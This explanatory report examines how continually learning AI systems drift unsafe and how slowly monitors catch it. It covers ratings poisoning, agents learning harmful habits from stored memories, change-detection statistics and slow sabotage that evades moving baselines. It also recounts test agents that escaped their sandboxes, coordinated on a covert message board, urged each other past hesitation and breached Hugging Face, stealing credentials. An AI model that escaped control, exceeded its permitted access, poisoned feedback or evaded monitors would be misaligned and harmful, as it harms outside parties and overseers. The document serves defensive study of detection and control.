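A stricter reader, which ignored any reaction that was not a clear verdict, kept four of five assistants close to the best achievable score for two weeks. By day 60, those four had dropped from scores of 53–60 to 9–22, a decline that a two-week trial would have missed. Nearly all their lessons were sound, and Kongsilp does not know why the scores fell.

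The models were far smaller than those in commercial chatbots, and the customers were simulated. Kongsilp's company paid for the work. Collapse in the shop meant that the assistant stopped completing purchases, not that it became abusive. So the experiments are evidence about how fast a learning system can go wrong, but much weaker evidence about what it would then do to people.

### How few hostile users it takes

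Users can also teach a system badly on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user who could only write prompts and vote replies up or down could change a model's answers for everybody. In a test with false financial news, the model picked the false claim 34% of the time before any tampering. About 100 poisoned ratings were enough to raise that rate by a statistically significant amount. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false claim 73% of the time.

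Hillel and colleagues found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, and much less on their share of the total. A large crowd of honest users may therefore not offset a few hostile ones, although companies often assume it will. The researchers suggest this is because the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones concern other subjects and do little to cancel them. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer that checked only general ability before a release would probably have released the poisoned model.

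The poisoned ratings had less effect when the model had to answer in its own words, as chatbots normally do. For the financial news and for facts about an invented animal, it mostly went back to its original answers. Even with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave a poisoned answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was the worrying exception. With 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000, the model left out a basic security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. It could already write the code both ways, so the ratings only had to make the insecure version more likely.

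The experiment by Hillel and colleagues does not show that 100 hostile programmers could take over Composer. They used models with about 7 billion weights, small by commercial standards, and could not test the private safeguards of a commercial service. One hundred votes would be one in 4 million of Tab's daily requests, a far smaller share than the one in 100 they tried. Jackson and colleagues also describe their own signal as noisy and say that progress takes large batches of data. However, a programming tool's users might approve insecure code without noticing the flaw.

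### Learning through stored text

A system can learn from its users without any change to its weights. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes how a model can improve its reply when the user's criticism is in its input, but loses the improvement once that text is gone. Memory software gets around this limitation by storing a record of a conversation or task, or a summary written by the model. When a similar request arrives, the software looks up relevant entries and adds them to what the model reads before replying.

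Learning from stored experience is the fastest form of live learning, because a new entry can affect the next reply with no training run or tests in between. An entry can also affect other users, since a company's service agent may draw on a single store of experience for all its customers.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how accumulated experience affects an agent's safety. They built a coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large openly available model, and gave it three rounds of ordinary programming problems. While solving them, the agent summarised useful strategies from its own work. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those summaries. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the summaries, but only 54.4% with them. The share of requests that led to a successful attack rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter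 of cases with the summaries, the agent neither refused nor produced a successful attack.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each showing past actions and the ratings they received. They then gave each agent a new request for which the highly rated action was wrong. In the medical example, an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user with a gunshot wound. The researchers tested seven leading models, and none behaved unsafely without the histories.

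Shao and colleagues also tried telling the agents that memories were for reference only and that they must decide independently. The instruction helped, but it did not restore the original behaviour:

| Measure | Without memory | With memory | With memory and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Harmful coding requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
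| Unsafe choices after reading past ratings (average) | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

To see how such a change develops, the researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. In the logs, the researchers found that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings.

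Safety declined more slowly when the models' weights were trained. Small models wrote coding tasks for themselves, solved them and learned from the results for 200 steps. Their safety, measured every ten steps, drifted downwards throughout, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. A round of safety training afterwards raised one such model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

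None of these agents served real people. The 200-step experiment involved no users, and it started from models that had not yet been trained to be assistants, so their safety may have been unusually fragile. The customer-service simulation had only ten test questions, so each answer moved the result by ten percentage points. The coding agent was tested with and without summaries, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the lessons and how much from having more text to read. The 40 histories were written to make the wrong action look attractive, so the 71.8% measures how easily ratings can mislead an agent and does not estimate how often they do.

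Steps and rounds also don't translate directly into hours. A busy service agent might handle 60 conversations in a few minutes, while a specialised one might take a month. In either case, a developer with logs as good as those in the refund experiment could find the conversation where the agent learned the bad habit and delete that conversation from its memory.

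## Why a changing system is hard to monitor

A developer can delete a bad lesson or restore an earlier checkpoint only after noticing that the system's behaviour has changed. That can take a long time when the harm is rare, because detecting a small rise in its rate requires grading tens of thousands of replies, or even millions. If the developer also updates the system every few hours, the version at fault may be replaced before enough of its replies have been graded.

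### Layers of monitoring

Among a provider's automated checks, only fast filters can stop a harmful reply before anyone reads it. But they must run almost instantly, so they work best on harm that is obvious from the text, such as a slur or instructions for making a weapon.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, the classifiers behind the filter use more computing power and can take longer, so they suit cases that are hard to judge quickly. If the user has already read the reply by the time these classifiers finish, they can shorten an incident but not prevent it. They check only replies that the filter has flagged, so they can't catch harmful replies that it missed.

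Periodic log reviews can find patterns that no single reply reveals, such as a service agent granting twice as many refunds as it did last month. The delay depends on how often the team reviews the logs. If it does so every Monday, a fault that starts at a random moment will run for an average of three and a half days before the next review.

User reports can reveal harm that no existing check was designed to detect, including harm that happens after the conversation ends. Sidhu and colleagues include everything from bug reports to news stories and police reports in this category. A report may arrive within minutes, or never if the user doesn't realise that the reply was wrong.

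Sidhu and colleagues reported no measured delay for any layer, so these timings are inferred from how each layer works. They also compared the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Six developers explicitly described monitoring their systems' outputs, and the other five were vague about it. A company may do more than its policy mentions.

One layer of monitoring isn't enough. The invented service that sends 1 million replies an hour normally produces 100 harmful ones. Suppose its filter catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each hour it flags 90 harmful replies and about 10,000 harmless ones. At 30 seconds per reply, reading them all would take about 84 people working at once. If a second classifier with the same error rates checks the flagged replies first, it passes on 81 harmful replies and 100 harmless ones, which two people could read. This assumes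 that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, but in practice the same odd phrasing may well cause both to misclassify a reply.

### How often monitors find the fault first

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's generative-AI services with its other cloud services, using the company's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents.

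| Measure | Generative-AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents found by monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Mean time to mitigate, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Microsoft does not disclose how long a unit is, so the last row shows that generative-AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate but not how many hours they took.

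Part of the gap may exist because the generative-AI services were newer. Of these services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of cloud service. The monitors were also less varied, with 25.9 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74.4 for other services. Engineers mitigated incidents faster when a monitor detected them, apparently in part because automated alerts often link to a troubleshooting guide.

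Most of these incidents were service faults, not harmful behaviour. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 49.8% involved slow or failing services, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and 14.5% involved bad output, including 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned.

The difference matters because a failed request usually produces an error that software can count. For example, one Microsoft monitor raises an alarm when more than 4% of a service's calls fail over 60 minutes. Such a monitor would count a request as successful even if a chatbot answered it with dangerous medical advice. Chen and colleagues observe that users often report bad output. People may therefore be the first to find more than 38.3% of harmful behaviour, but the study has no separate figure for it.

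A newer study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), analysed 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs language models. Automated checks found 115 of them (74%) before a customer complained, leaving 26% for people to find. That share is lower than the earlier 38.3%, but it may not reflect an improvement, because the newer study covers only one platform and excludes minor incidents.

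Ranganathan and colleagues also report times in hours, from the onset of the fault to its mitigation. A quarter of the April incidents lasted more than about 32 hours, and a quarter of the May incidents lasted more than about 49. These were service faults too, and only about five of the 156 incidents involved invalid output, by the study's categories.

Low traffic was one cause of late detection in the study. Monitors get little evidence when a service handles few requests or when a harm occurs in few replies.

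### How many outputs it takes to notice a change

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with watching a stream of observations and raising an alarm soon after the stream changes, without too many false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of its usual variation, too little to spot by eye. A standard method detects the change after 60 observations, which take two months at one reading a day, or one second at 60 readings a second. A lower alarm threshold would have been faster, but it would have set off a false alarm long before the change.

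The method in the example is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page proposed in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). It keeps a running tally. For each new observation, the monitor works out how probable that result would be under the new behaviour and divides it by how probable it would be under the old. It adds the logarithm of this ratio, called the log-likelihood ratio, to the tally. If the tally falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero, and if the tally reaches a threshold *b*, the monitor raises an alarm:

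*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ln(probability under new behaviour ÷ probability under old behaviour))

alarm when *W*ₙ ≥ *b*

Without the reset, a long spell of good behaviour would push the tally far below zero, and a later change would go unnoticed until the tally had climbed all the way back.

Suppose the invented service's harmful share rises from 1 to 5 in 10,000, and a perfect grader labels a sample of its outputs as harmful or harmless. A harmful output is five times as probable under the new behaviour, so it adds ln 5, or about 1.61, to the tally. A harmless output is slightly less probable, so it subtracts 0.0004. Before the change, 10,000 outputs add 1.61 and subtract about 4, so the tally keeps returning to zero. After the change, they add 8.05 and still subtract about 4, so the tally climbs by about 4.05.

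Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how fast any such method can be. When false alarms are rare, the shortest average delay, measured in the worst case, is approximately:

delay ≈ ln(γ) ÷ *D*

Here γ is the average number of graded outputs between false alarms. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old behaviour, the average amount one output adds to the tally after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats *D* as the average evidence each output supplies, and a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms has to collect ln(γ) of it before raising the alarm. CUSUM comes as close to this limit as any method can. Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is optimal by Lorden's measure, as *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) recounts.

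Suppose the developer grades 10,000 outputs an hour and accepts one false alarm per 10 million graded outputs, or about one every six weeks. Then ln(γ) is 16.1 and *D* is 0.000405, so the perfect grader needs about 39,800 outputs, which takes about four hours.

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 34 minutes to the delay. The size of the change affects the delay much more. If the harmful share had only doubled, from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the perfect grader would have taken about 42 hours to detect it.

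### What an imperfect grader costs

Every grader makes mistakes, so suppose this one has the same error rates as the filter above, catching 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 outputs an hour, it flags about 101 before the change and about 104 after. The hourly count varies by about ten in either direction by chance, so the rise is hard to tell from noise. *D* drops to 0.00000627, and the delay grows to about 2.6 million outputs, or 10.7 days.

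Nearly all of that 10.7-day delay comes from harmless outputs that the grader wrongly flags. A grader that missed half of the harmful outputs but never flagged a harmless one would need about eight hours. If a second grader with the same error rates checked each flagged output, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first grader's, the delay would fall to a little over eight hours.

Cursor can use live learning to update Composer every five hours. If a new checkpoint introduced a harmful change, the perfect grader would raise the alarm about an hour before the next release. With the imperfect grader, Cursor could release 51 more checkpoints before the alarm. The evidence would then come from dozens of versions, and engineers would have to work out which one introduced the fault.

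Grading more replies helps. The table compares grading a sample of 10,000 replies an hour with grading all 1 million, with one false alarm allowed every 1,000 hours in each case. The last column shows how many harmful replies above the normal level the service sends before the alarm.

| Grader | Outputs graded per hour | Shortest average delay | Extra harmful replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10,000 | 4.0 hours | 1,600 |
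| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 10,000 | 10.7 days | 103,000 |
| Perfect | 1 million | 3 minutes | 20 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1 million | 3.3 hours | 1,300 |

A mediocre filter that covers every reply would therefore detect this change slightly sooner than a perfect grader that checks one reply in a hundred. Nobody has to read the flagged replies, because only their count matters here. But such a small rise in the count is meaningful only if nothing else affects it.

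### When the normal level keeps moving

The calculation assumes that the developer knows how the system normally behaves, that this behavior stays the same until a single change, and that each output is independent of the others. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) gives reasons to doubt all three assumptions for deployed models, because users adapt to earlier replies, the mix of users shifts, and updates alter the model. The imperfect grader is especially vulnerable to these changes. In the example, a fivefold rise in harm increased its flags by 3.5%, and a news story that led more people to ask about violence could easily increase them by as much with no fault in the system.

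Each new checkpoint can also change the normal level of harmful outputs for legitimate reasons. If the developer replaces a healthy version after five hours, at 10,000 outputs an hour, a perfect grader would find about five harmful outputs in that time. It could easily find two or eight by chance, so the developer would replace the version before learning its normal level accurately. Xie points out that after a real shift, a developer may have to discard earlier estimates of the system's reliability and make new ones.

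One response is to let the baseline move with the system. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested this in a simulation. Five agents, each a language model with a memory, asked one another 50 questions. The answers to ten of them changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. A monitor summarised the group's behaviour as one number and raised an alarm when that number left its usual range.

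When the researchers fixed the usual range early in the simulation, the monitor raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Recalculating the range from the latest 200 rounds removed most of them. The researchers then turned one agent into a saboteur that eventually gave a useless answer 75% of the time. The monitor caught the saboteur when this change took 10 rounds. When it took 800 rounds, the usual range shifted too, and the monitored number stayed mostly inside it. The slow attack also did more lasting damage, since the honest agents' accuracy partly recovered after the fast attack but settled at a lower level after the slow one.

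Helm and colleagues conjecture that any monitor with a fixed baseline will flag legitimate learning, and any monitor with a moving baseline will miss slow sabotage. They proved the second part for the type of monitor they built, but not for monitors in general. Their saboteur changed slowly on purpose, but live learning could cause an equally slow decline without an attacker, like the gradual loss of safety that Shao and colleagues measured over 200 training steps.

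A developer could keep both baselines, comparing each checkpoint with the last few versions and with a trusted version from months ago. The comparison with the older version would still raise alarms about legitimate improvements, and somebody would have to examine each alarm. But a slow decline would eventually trigger an alarm too.

Sometimes a system has no healthy period to use as a baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in long chatbot dialogues, performance began to decline from the first turn. The researchers also tried CUSUM on dialogues without this decline, in which they had scheduled a change. They developed the rule on one model and applied it unchanged to two others, where it caught 6 of 18 changes in one and 1 of 18 in the other within 33 turns. A simpler rule on a different measure caught 11 and 16 of the 18, but raised false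 alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues where nothing had changed. These samples are small, and a monitor that pools thousands of chats would have far more evidence than one watching a single conversation. Still, the results suggest that a monitor tuned on one model may not work on the next.

An attacker who understands the monitor can delay detection further by keeping the change small, because the delay grows as *D* shrinks. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies a version of this problem in which the new behaviour gets closer to the old as the limit on false alarms gets stricter.

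### Harm that the monitor does not measure

CUSUM tracks whatever score the developer gives it. Statisticians have ways to handle a change of unknown size, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024) credits Lorden's original paper with one of them. None of these methods helps with a harm that nobody thought to grade. If a team grades replies for insults and dangerous instructions, a chatbot can start encouraging users' delusions without changing either score. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o in much the same way.

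Other harms only become visible later. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) discusses a blood test in development that uses machine learning to detect cancer early. Its developers check each prediction against a doctor's diagnosis, which may come up to 30 months later. Even then the comparison may be unreliable, because the test result affects what patients and doctors do next. Chatbot advice about money or medicine has the same problems, and the developer usually never learns what happened to the user.

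Harm can also occur outside the developer's systems, such as when an agent does damage on somebody else's computers. Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of harm may be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and businesses that build products on the model, so no single organisation has all of them. Developers have sometimes failed to notice what their own agents were doing.

Privacy limits what a developer can record. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies get users' informed consent or anonymise the data, and collect as little sensitive material as possible. They acknowledge that this makes incidents harder to trace, and that attackers can sometimes identify people from anonymised records. A team that stores only hourly counts of flagged replies protects its users well, but it can't regrade last week's conversations for a harm it discovered today. Keeping the full text for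 a short period is a reasonable compromise, as long as that period is longer than the team usually takes to notice a fault. With the imperfect grader above, a seven-day limit would delete the first replies affected by the change before the alarm went off.

Even a monitor that measures the right thing can produce more alerts than the staff can investigate. If they can properly investigate ten alerts a day and receive 200, how soon they find a real problem depends mostly on which alerts they open first. Chen and colleagues found that false alarms delayed work on real incidents. A team can reduce the number of alerts by raising the threshold or averaging over a longer period, but both make the monitor slower to detect problems.

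### Testing each update before release

A developer could try to catch the fault before release, when no user is exposed. The number of tests this takes follows from a short calculation known as the rule of three. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance that it gives *n* clean replies in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To exclude that failure rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough clean replies to bring this chance down to 5%:

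(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean replies. Grading them at 10,000 an hour takes three hours of a five-hour cycle. With the imperfect grader, people would also have to check about 300 harmless replies it flagged.

Requiring a clean run is a problem when some harm is normal. A normal version of the invented service produces 1 harmful reply in 10,000, so it would pass this test about one time in 20. The developer could rule out only the higher level of 5 in 10,000, which takes about 6,000 clean replies, but a normal version would still fail about 45% of the time. A longer test that allows a few harmful replies would separate good versions from bad ones more reliably, but it would take up more of the cycle.

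The rule assumes that the test prompts are a fair sample of real use. Thirty thousand clean replies to single questions are weak evidence about long conversations or about tricks that no tester tried.

Frequent updates also make monitoring harder because many small declines can add up without any single release failing its test. Feng and colleagues call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug can be almost as good as the last while the standard of treatment slowly falls. Suppose a company treats a drop of up to 0.2 points on its quality test as noise. With a new checkpoint every five hours, it could approve all 33 releases in a week and lose 6.6 points. A rule like Cursor's, which blocks a checkpoint if tests show a significant loss of quality, has this weakness if it compares each checkpoint only with the previous one.

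Feng and colleagues simulated several approval rules for medical software. Performance regularly declined bit by bit under the simple rules, such as one that compared each new version only with the current one. Stricter rules, which also took earlier approved versions into account and limited errors across the whole series of tests, controlled the decline and still let most good updates through. But the simulations assumed that the patients and the data source stayed the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such methods' guarantees depend on that assumption. A chatbot's users and their questions change constantly, so a developer that adopted these rules would also need to keep updating its test prompts and rerunning the older versions on them.

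## How long developers took to notice what their agents did

An AI agent can do serious damage before there is enough evidence for a monitor to raise an alarm. A single action, such as copying a private file, may cause that damage, and the next action can follow within seconds. If the damage happens on someone else's computers, the developer may be the last to find out.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and searched for its answers online. Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself. OpenAI learned a week later that its agents were responsible.

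Most of the agents' activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part, but it ran without the safeguards in customers' versions. Strictly speaking, no deployed system failed, although the harm reached an outside company. The case is still the best available evidence on detection because OpenAI published the times of many events to the minute.

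### Two months of warning signs

OpenAI's technical report, released on 26 August, describes agents working in sealed test environments with access to an internal service that supplied software. On 8 May, one agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open. It tried to reach the internet and failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the software service asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly with information from the board.

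An OpenAI team noticed some of this at about the same time, including an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

A second chance came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. The agents had gained administrator access to the software service the day before and kept it for another eight days.

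Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the service. Staff opened a security incident the next day, found an administrator account that no person had created, and took the service offline. A rebuilt version came online at 01:16 on 6 July (all times are UTC), and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt version came online.

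### Forty-four hours at Hugging Face

On 9 July, agents took control of someone else's application on Modal, a cloud service. The next day they found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed online. At 04:38 on 11 July, a Hugging Face server returned confidential data to them, and 26 minutes later the company's own credentials were on the message board.

The agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's system to controlling several clusters of servers in under 13 hours, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face. By the end, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's timeline puts the last theft from Hugging Face at 00:54 on 13 July, about 44 hours after the first leak.

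Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and blamed an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

At 12:03 on 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity on the software service. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. On 20 July, they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with a break-in to its own systems, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

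| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff see forbidden internet access, about 26 May | Alert on 19 July | About 54 days |
| Network-scanning alert, 27 June | Alert on 19 July | About 22 days |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | Alert on 19 July | 11 days 12 hours |
| Agents take over the application on Modal, 9 July | Alert on 19 July | 10 days 4 hours |
| First leak from Hugging Face, 11 July | Alert on 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
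| First leak from Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents, 20 July | About 9 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents, 20 July | About 4 days |
| Alert on 19 July | Responders begin stopping the evaluation | 5 hours 34 minutes |

Hugging Face ended the exposure window more than six days before OpenAI's alert. If the agents had continued until OpenAI began stopping them, the window would have lasted about 205 hours instead of 44. A smaller company without security staff might well have had to wait that long.

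The agents also did damage in the hours after the alert. At 14:43 on 19 July, while responders were still investigating, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, from OpenAI's own systems. They later gained full control of a research cluster. Early on 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

Reuters reported the delay before OpenAI gave its own timeline. Its article, which The Straits Times published as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, relied mostly on unnamed sources. They said Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI made contact, and that OpenAI's staff had found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

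OpenAI's technical report later confirmed the main dates. The two accounts may disagree about when the companies first made contact, which Reuters put at about 20 July and OpenAI at 17 July, though on the earlier date OpenAI was asking only as a customer. OpenAI's account of its own delay is more damaging than Reuters's. Reuters wrote that at least a week passed between the model's first troubling behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that it was responsible. According to OpenAI's dates, its staff first saw such behaviour nearly eight weeks before that realisation.

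### Alerts without recognition

Before 19 July, an internal team, an on-call responder and a security tool at OpenAI had each detected part of the problem, but nobody had put the parts together. As late as 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board and its significance, even though on-call staff had connected it to the evaluation eight days earlier. Time to detect therefore depended more on whether a warning reached somebody who understood it than on how sensitive any monitor was.

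The warnings were probably easy to dismiss because ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an alert about hacking during the test could look like a sign that the test was working. Four of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, at high speed, and staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on weekends, which may have affected who saw them.

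On 5 July, staff misjudged the kind of failure they faced and treated the outage as a security fault. They closed the route the agents had used, and the rebuild cleared the message board as a side effect. But the evaluation restarted with models that still tended to look for ways out, and these models found another one. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security issue. The company later attributed it to misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways the company did not intend.

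### What carries over to public products

OpenAI argues that its public products are much less likely to behave this way. They have a system prompt that discourages harmful actions, filters that block dangerous requests, and an optional second model that reviews risky steps before an agent takes them. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal set-up.

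That is a large reduction, but OpenAI measured it itself and describes some of this work as preliminary. Even a small rate can matter in a service with many users. Suppose 1 in 100 test runs led to an attack, and normal safeguards cut this to 1 in 10,000. An agent service that handled 1 million tasks a day would still produce 100 attacks daily. This surely overstates the risk, because few customers set tasks like ExploitGym's. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

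Still, the first attempts to escape came during a task with inaccessible spreadsheet links and another with a missing file, not during a hacking test. Customers often give agents tasks like these, so an agent that keeps trying when it should report a broken link could cause trouble in a public product too.

During the intrusion, one agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, and it paused. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. A human supervisor would have had six minutes to find that exchange among all the others and intervene.

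### Slower discoveries elsewhere

The Hugging Face incident was the most severe that OpenAI had identified. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general alleged were at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The count does not measure how long each incident went unnoticed.

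ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions an Australian government website among the targets that came to light after July. The site was reportedly a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent is said to have reached non-public files there on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, though these dates are less certain than those for Hugging Face. If they are right, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, which heard 84 days after the event.

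The intrusion at Medicare would have come before the one at Hugging Face, yet OpenAI discovered it later. This is plausible for a quiet intrusion, because an agent that reads some files and leaves does not crash a server, and a victim that has noticed nothing cannot alert the developer.

Agents can also overwhelm people who notice them immediately. On a German programming wiki, agents reportedly created about 400 pages a day while a single moderator deleted about 100. At those rates, about 2,100 unwanted pages would pile up in a week. Early detection does little to help volunteers in that position until the developer stops the agents.

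### What OpenAI promised in August

Before July, OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI had not turned them on for these evaluations. After the incident, OpenAI made them mandatory when training or evaluating any model that has access to tools and is at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level.

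The company also promised a central process for responding to misaligned behaviour. It is meant to specify in advance which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. These rules address the failures of May and June more directly than a better monitor would.

The technical report gives two 30-minute targets. The monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects the staff on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

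A team could therefore meet both targets and still take an hour, plus the time the monitor needed to spot the behaviour. On 11 July, stolen company credentials appeared on the message board 29 minutes after the agents' first hostile upload to Hugging Face, so an hour would have been too slow to prevent the theft. The targets would have helped only if a monitor had caught the agents earlier, when they left the test environment.

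In August, OpenAI was still building tools to end an evaluation if nobody answered an alert. It said its eventual goal was fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

### What OpenAI had done by December

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's new monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In July, OpenAI took eleven and a half days to act on an alert after agents regained internet access. The September figures come from OpenAI, but they are stronger evidence than simulation results because they describe an actual escape.

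OpenAI has also replayed the July incident with its newer monitors. In the replay, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. The test was also easy, since OpenAI had used its investigation to improve how its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour. The replay's 30 hours probably count from a second escape on the night of 9 July, because agents first regained internet access on 8 July, more than three days before the breach.

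By the end of October, the monitoring covered every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. Diario TI describes four layers. First, fast probes look for worrying patterns inside the model. Second, another model reviews whatever the probes flag. Third, an investigating agent can read the full history. Fourth, for sensitive work, an automated investigation compares that history with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. OpenAI sends the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes didn't flag, so the later layers can catch some of what the probes miss.

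Some automatic stop controls were in place by 18 November. If a research model reaches the internet, the system now alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work, EconoTimes reports. A tool called Control Room can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and the most capable research models also halt if Control Room becomes unavailable. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that the control is in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own.

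The 35 seconds and July's 5 hours 34 minutes are not comparable, because Control Room's time starts when somebody gives the order, whereas the July figure starts at the alert and includes the time staff spent working out what was wrong. Automatic pausing does more to shorten that part of the delay, but only for events that OpenAI has told the system to look for, such as an agent reaching the internet. Misuse of a website that an agent has permission to visit is harder to define.

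Repair took far longer than detection. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research systems. The company kept its largest planned run on hold after that. After the September escape, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

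Pausing sets a company back, which may discourage companies from declaring an incident. OpenAI said that its autumn pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether rival laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model.

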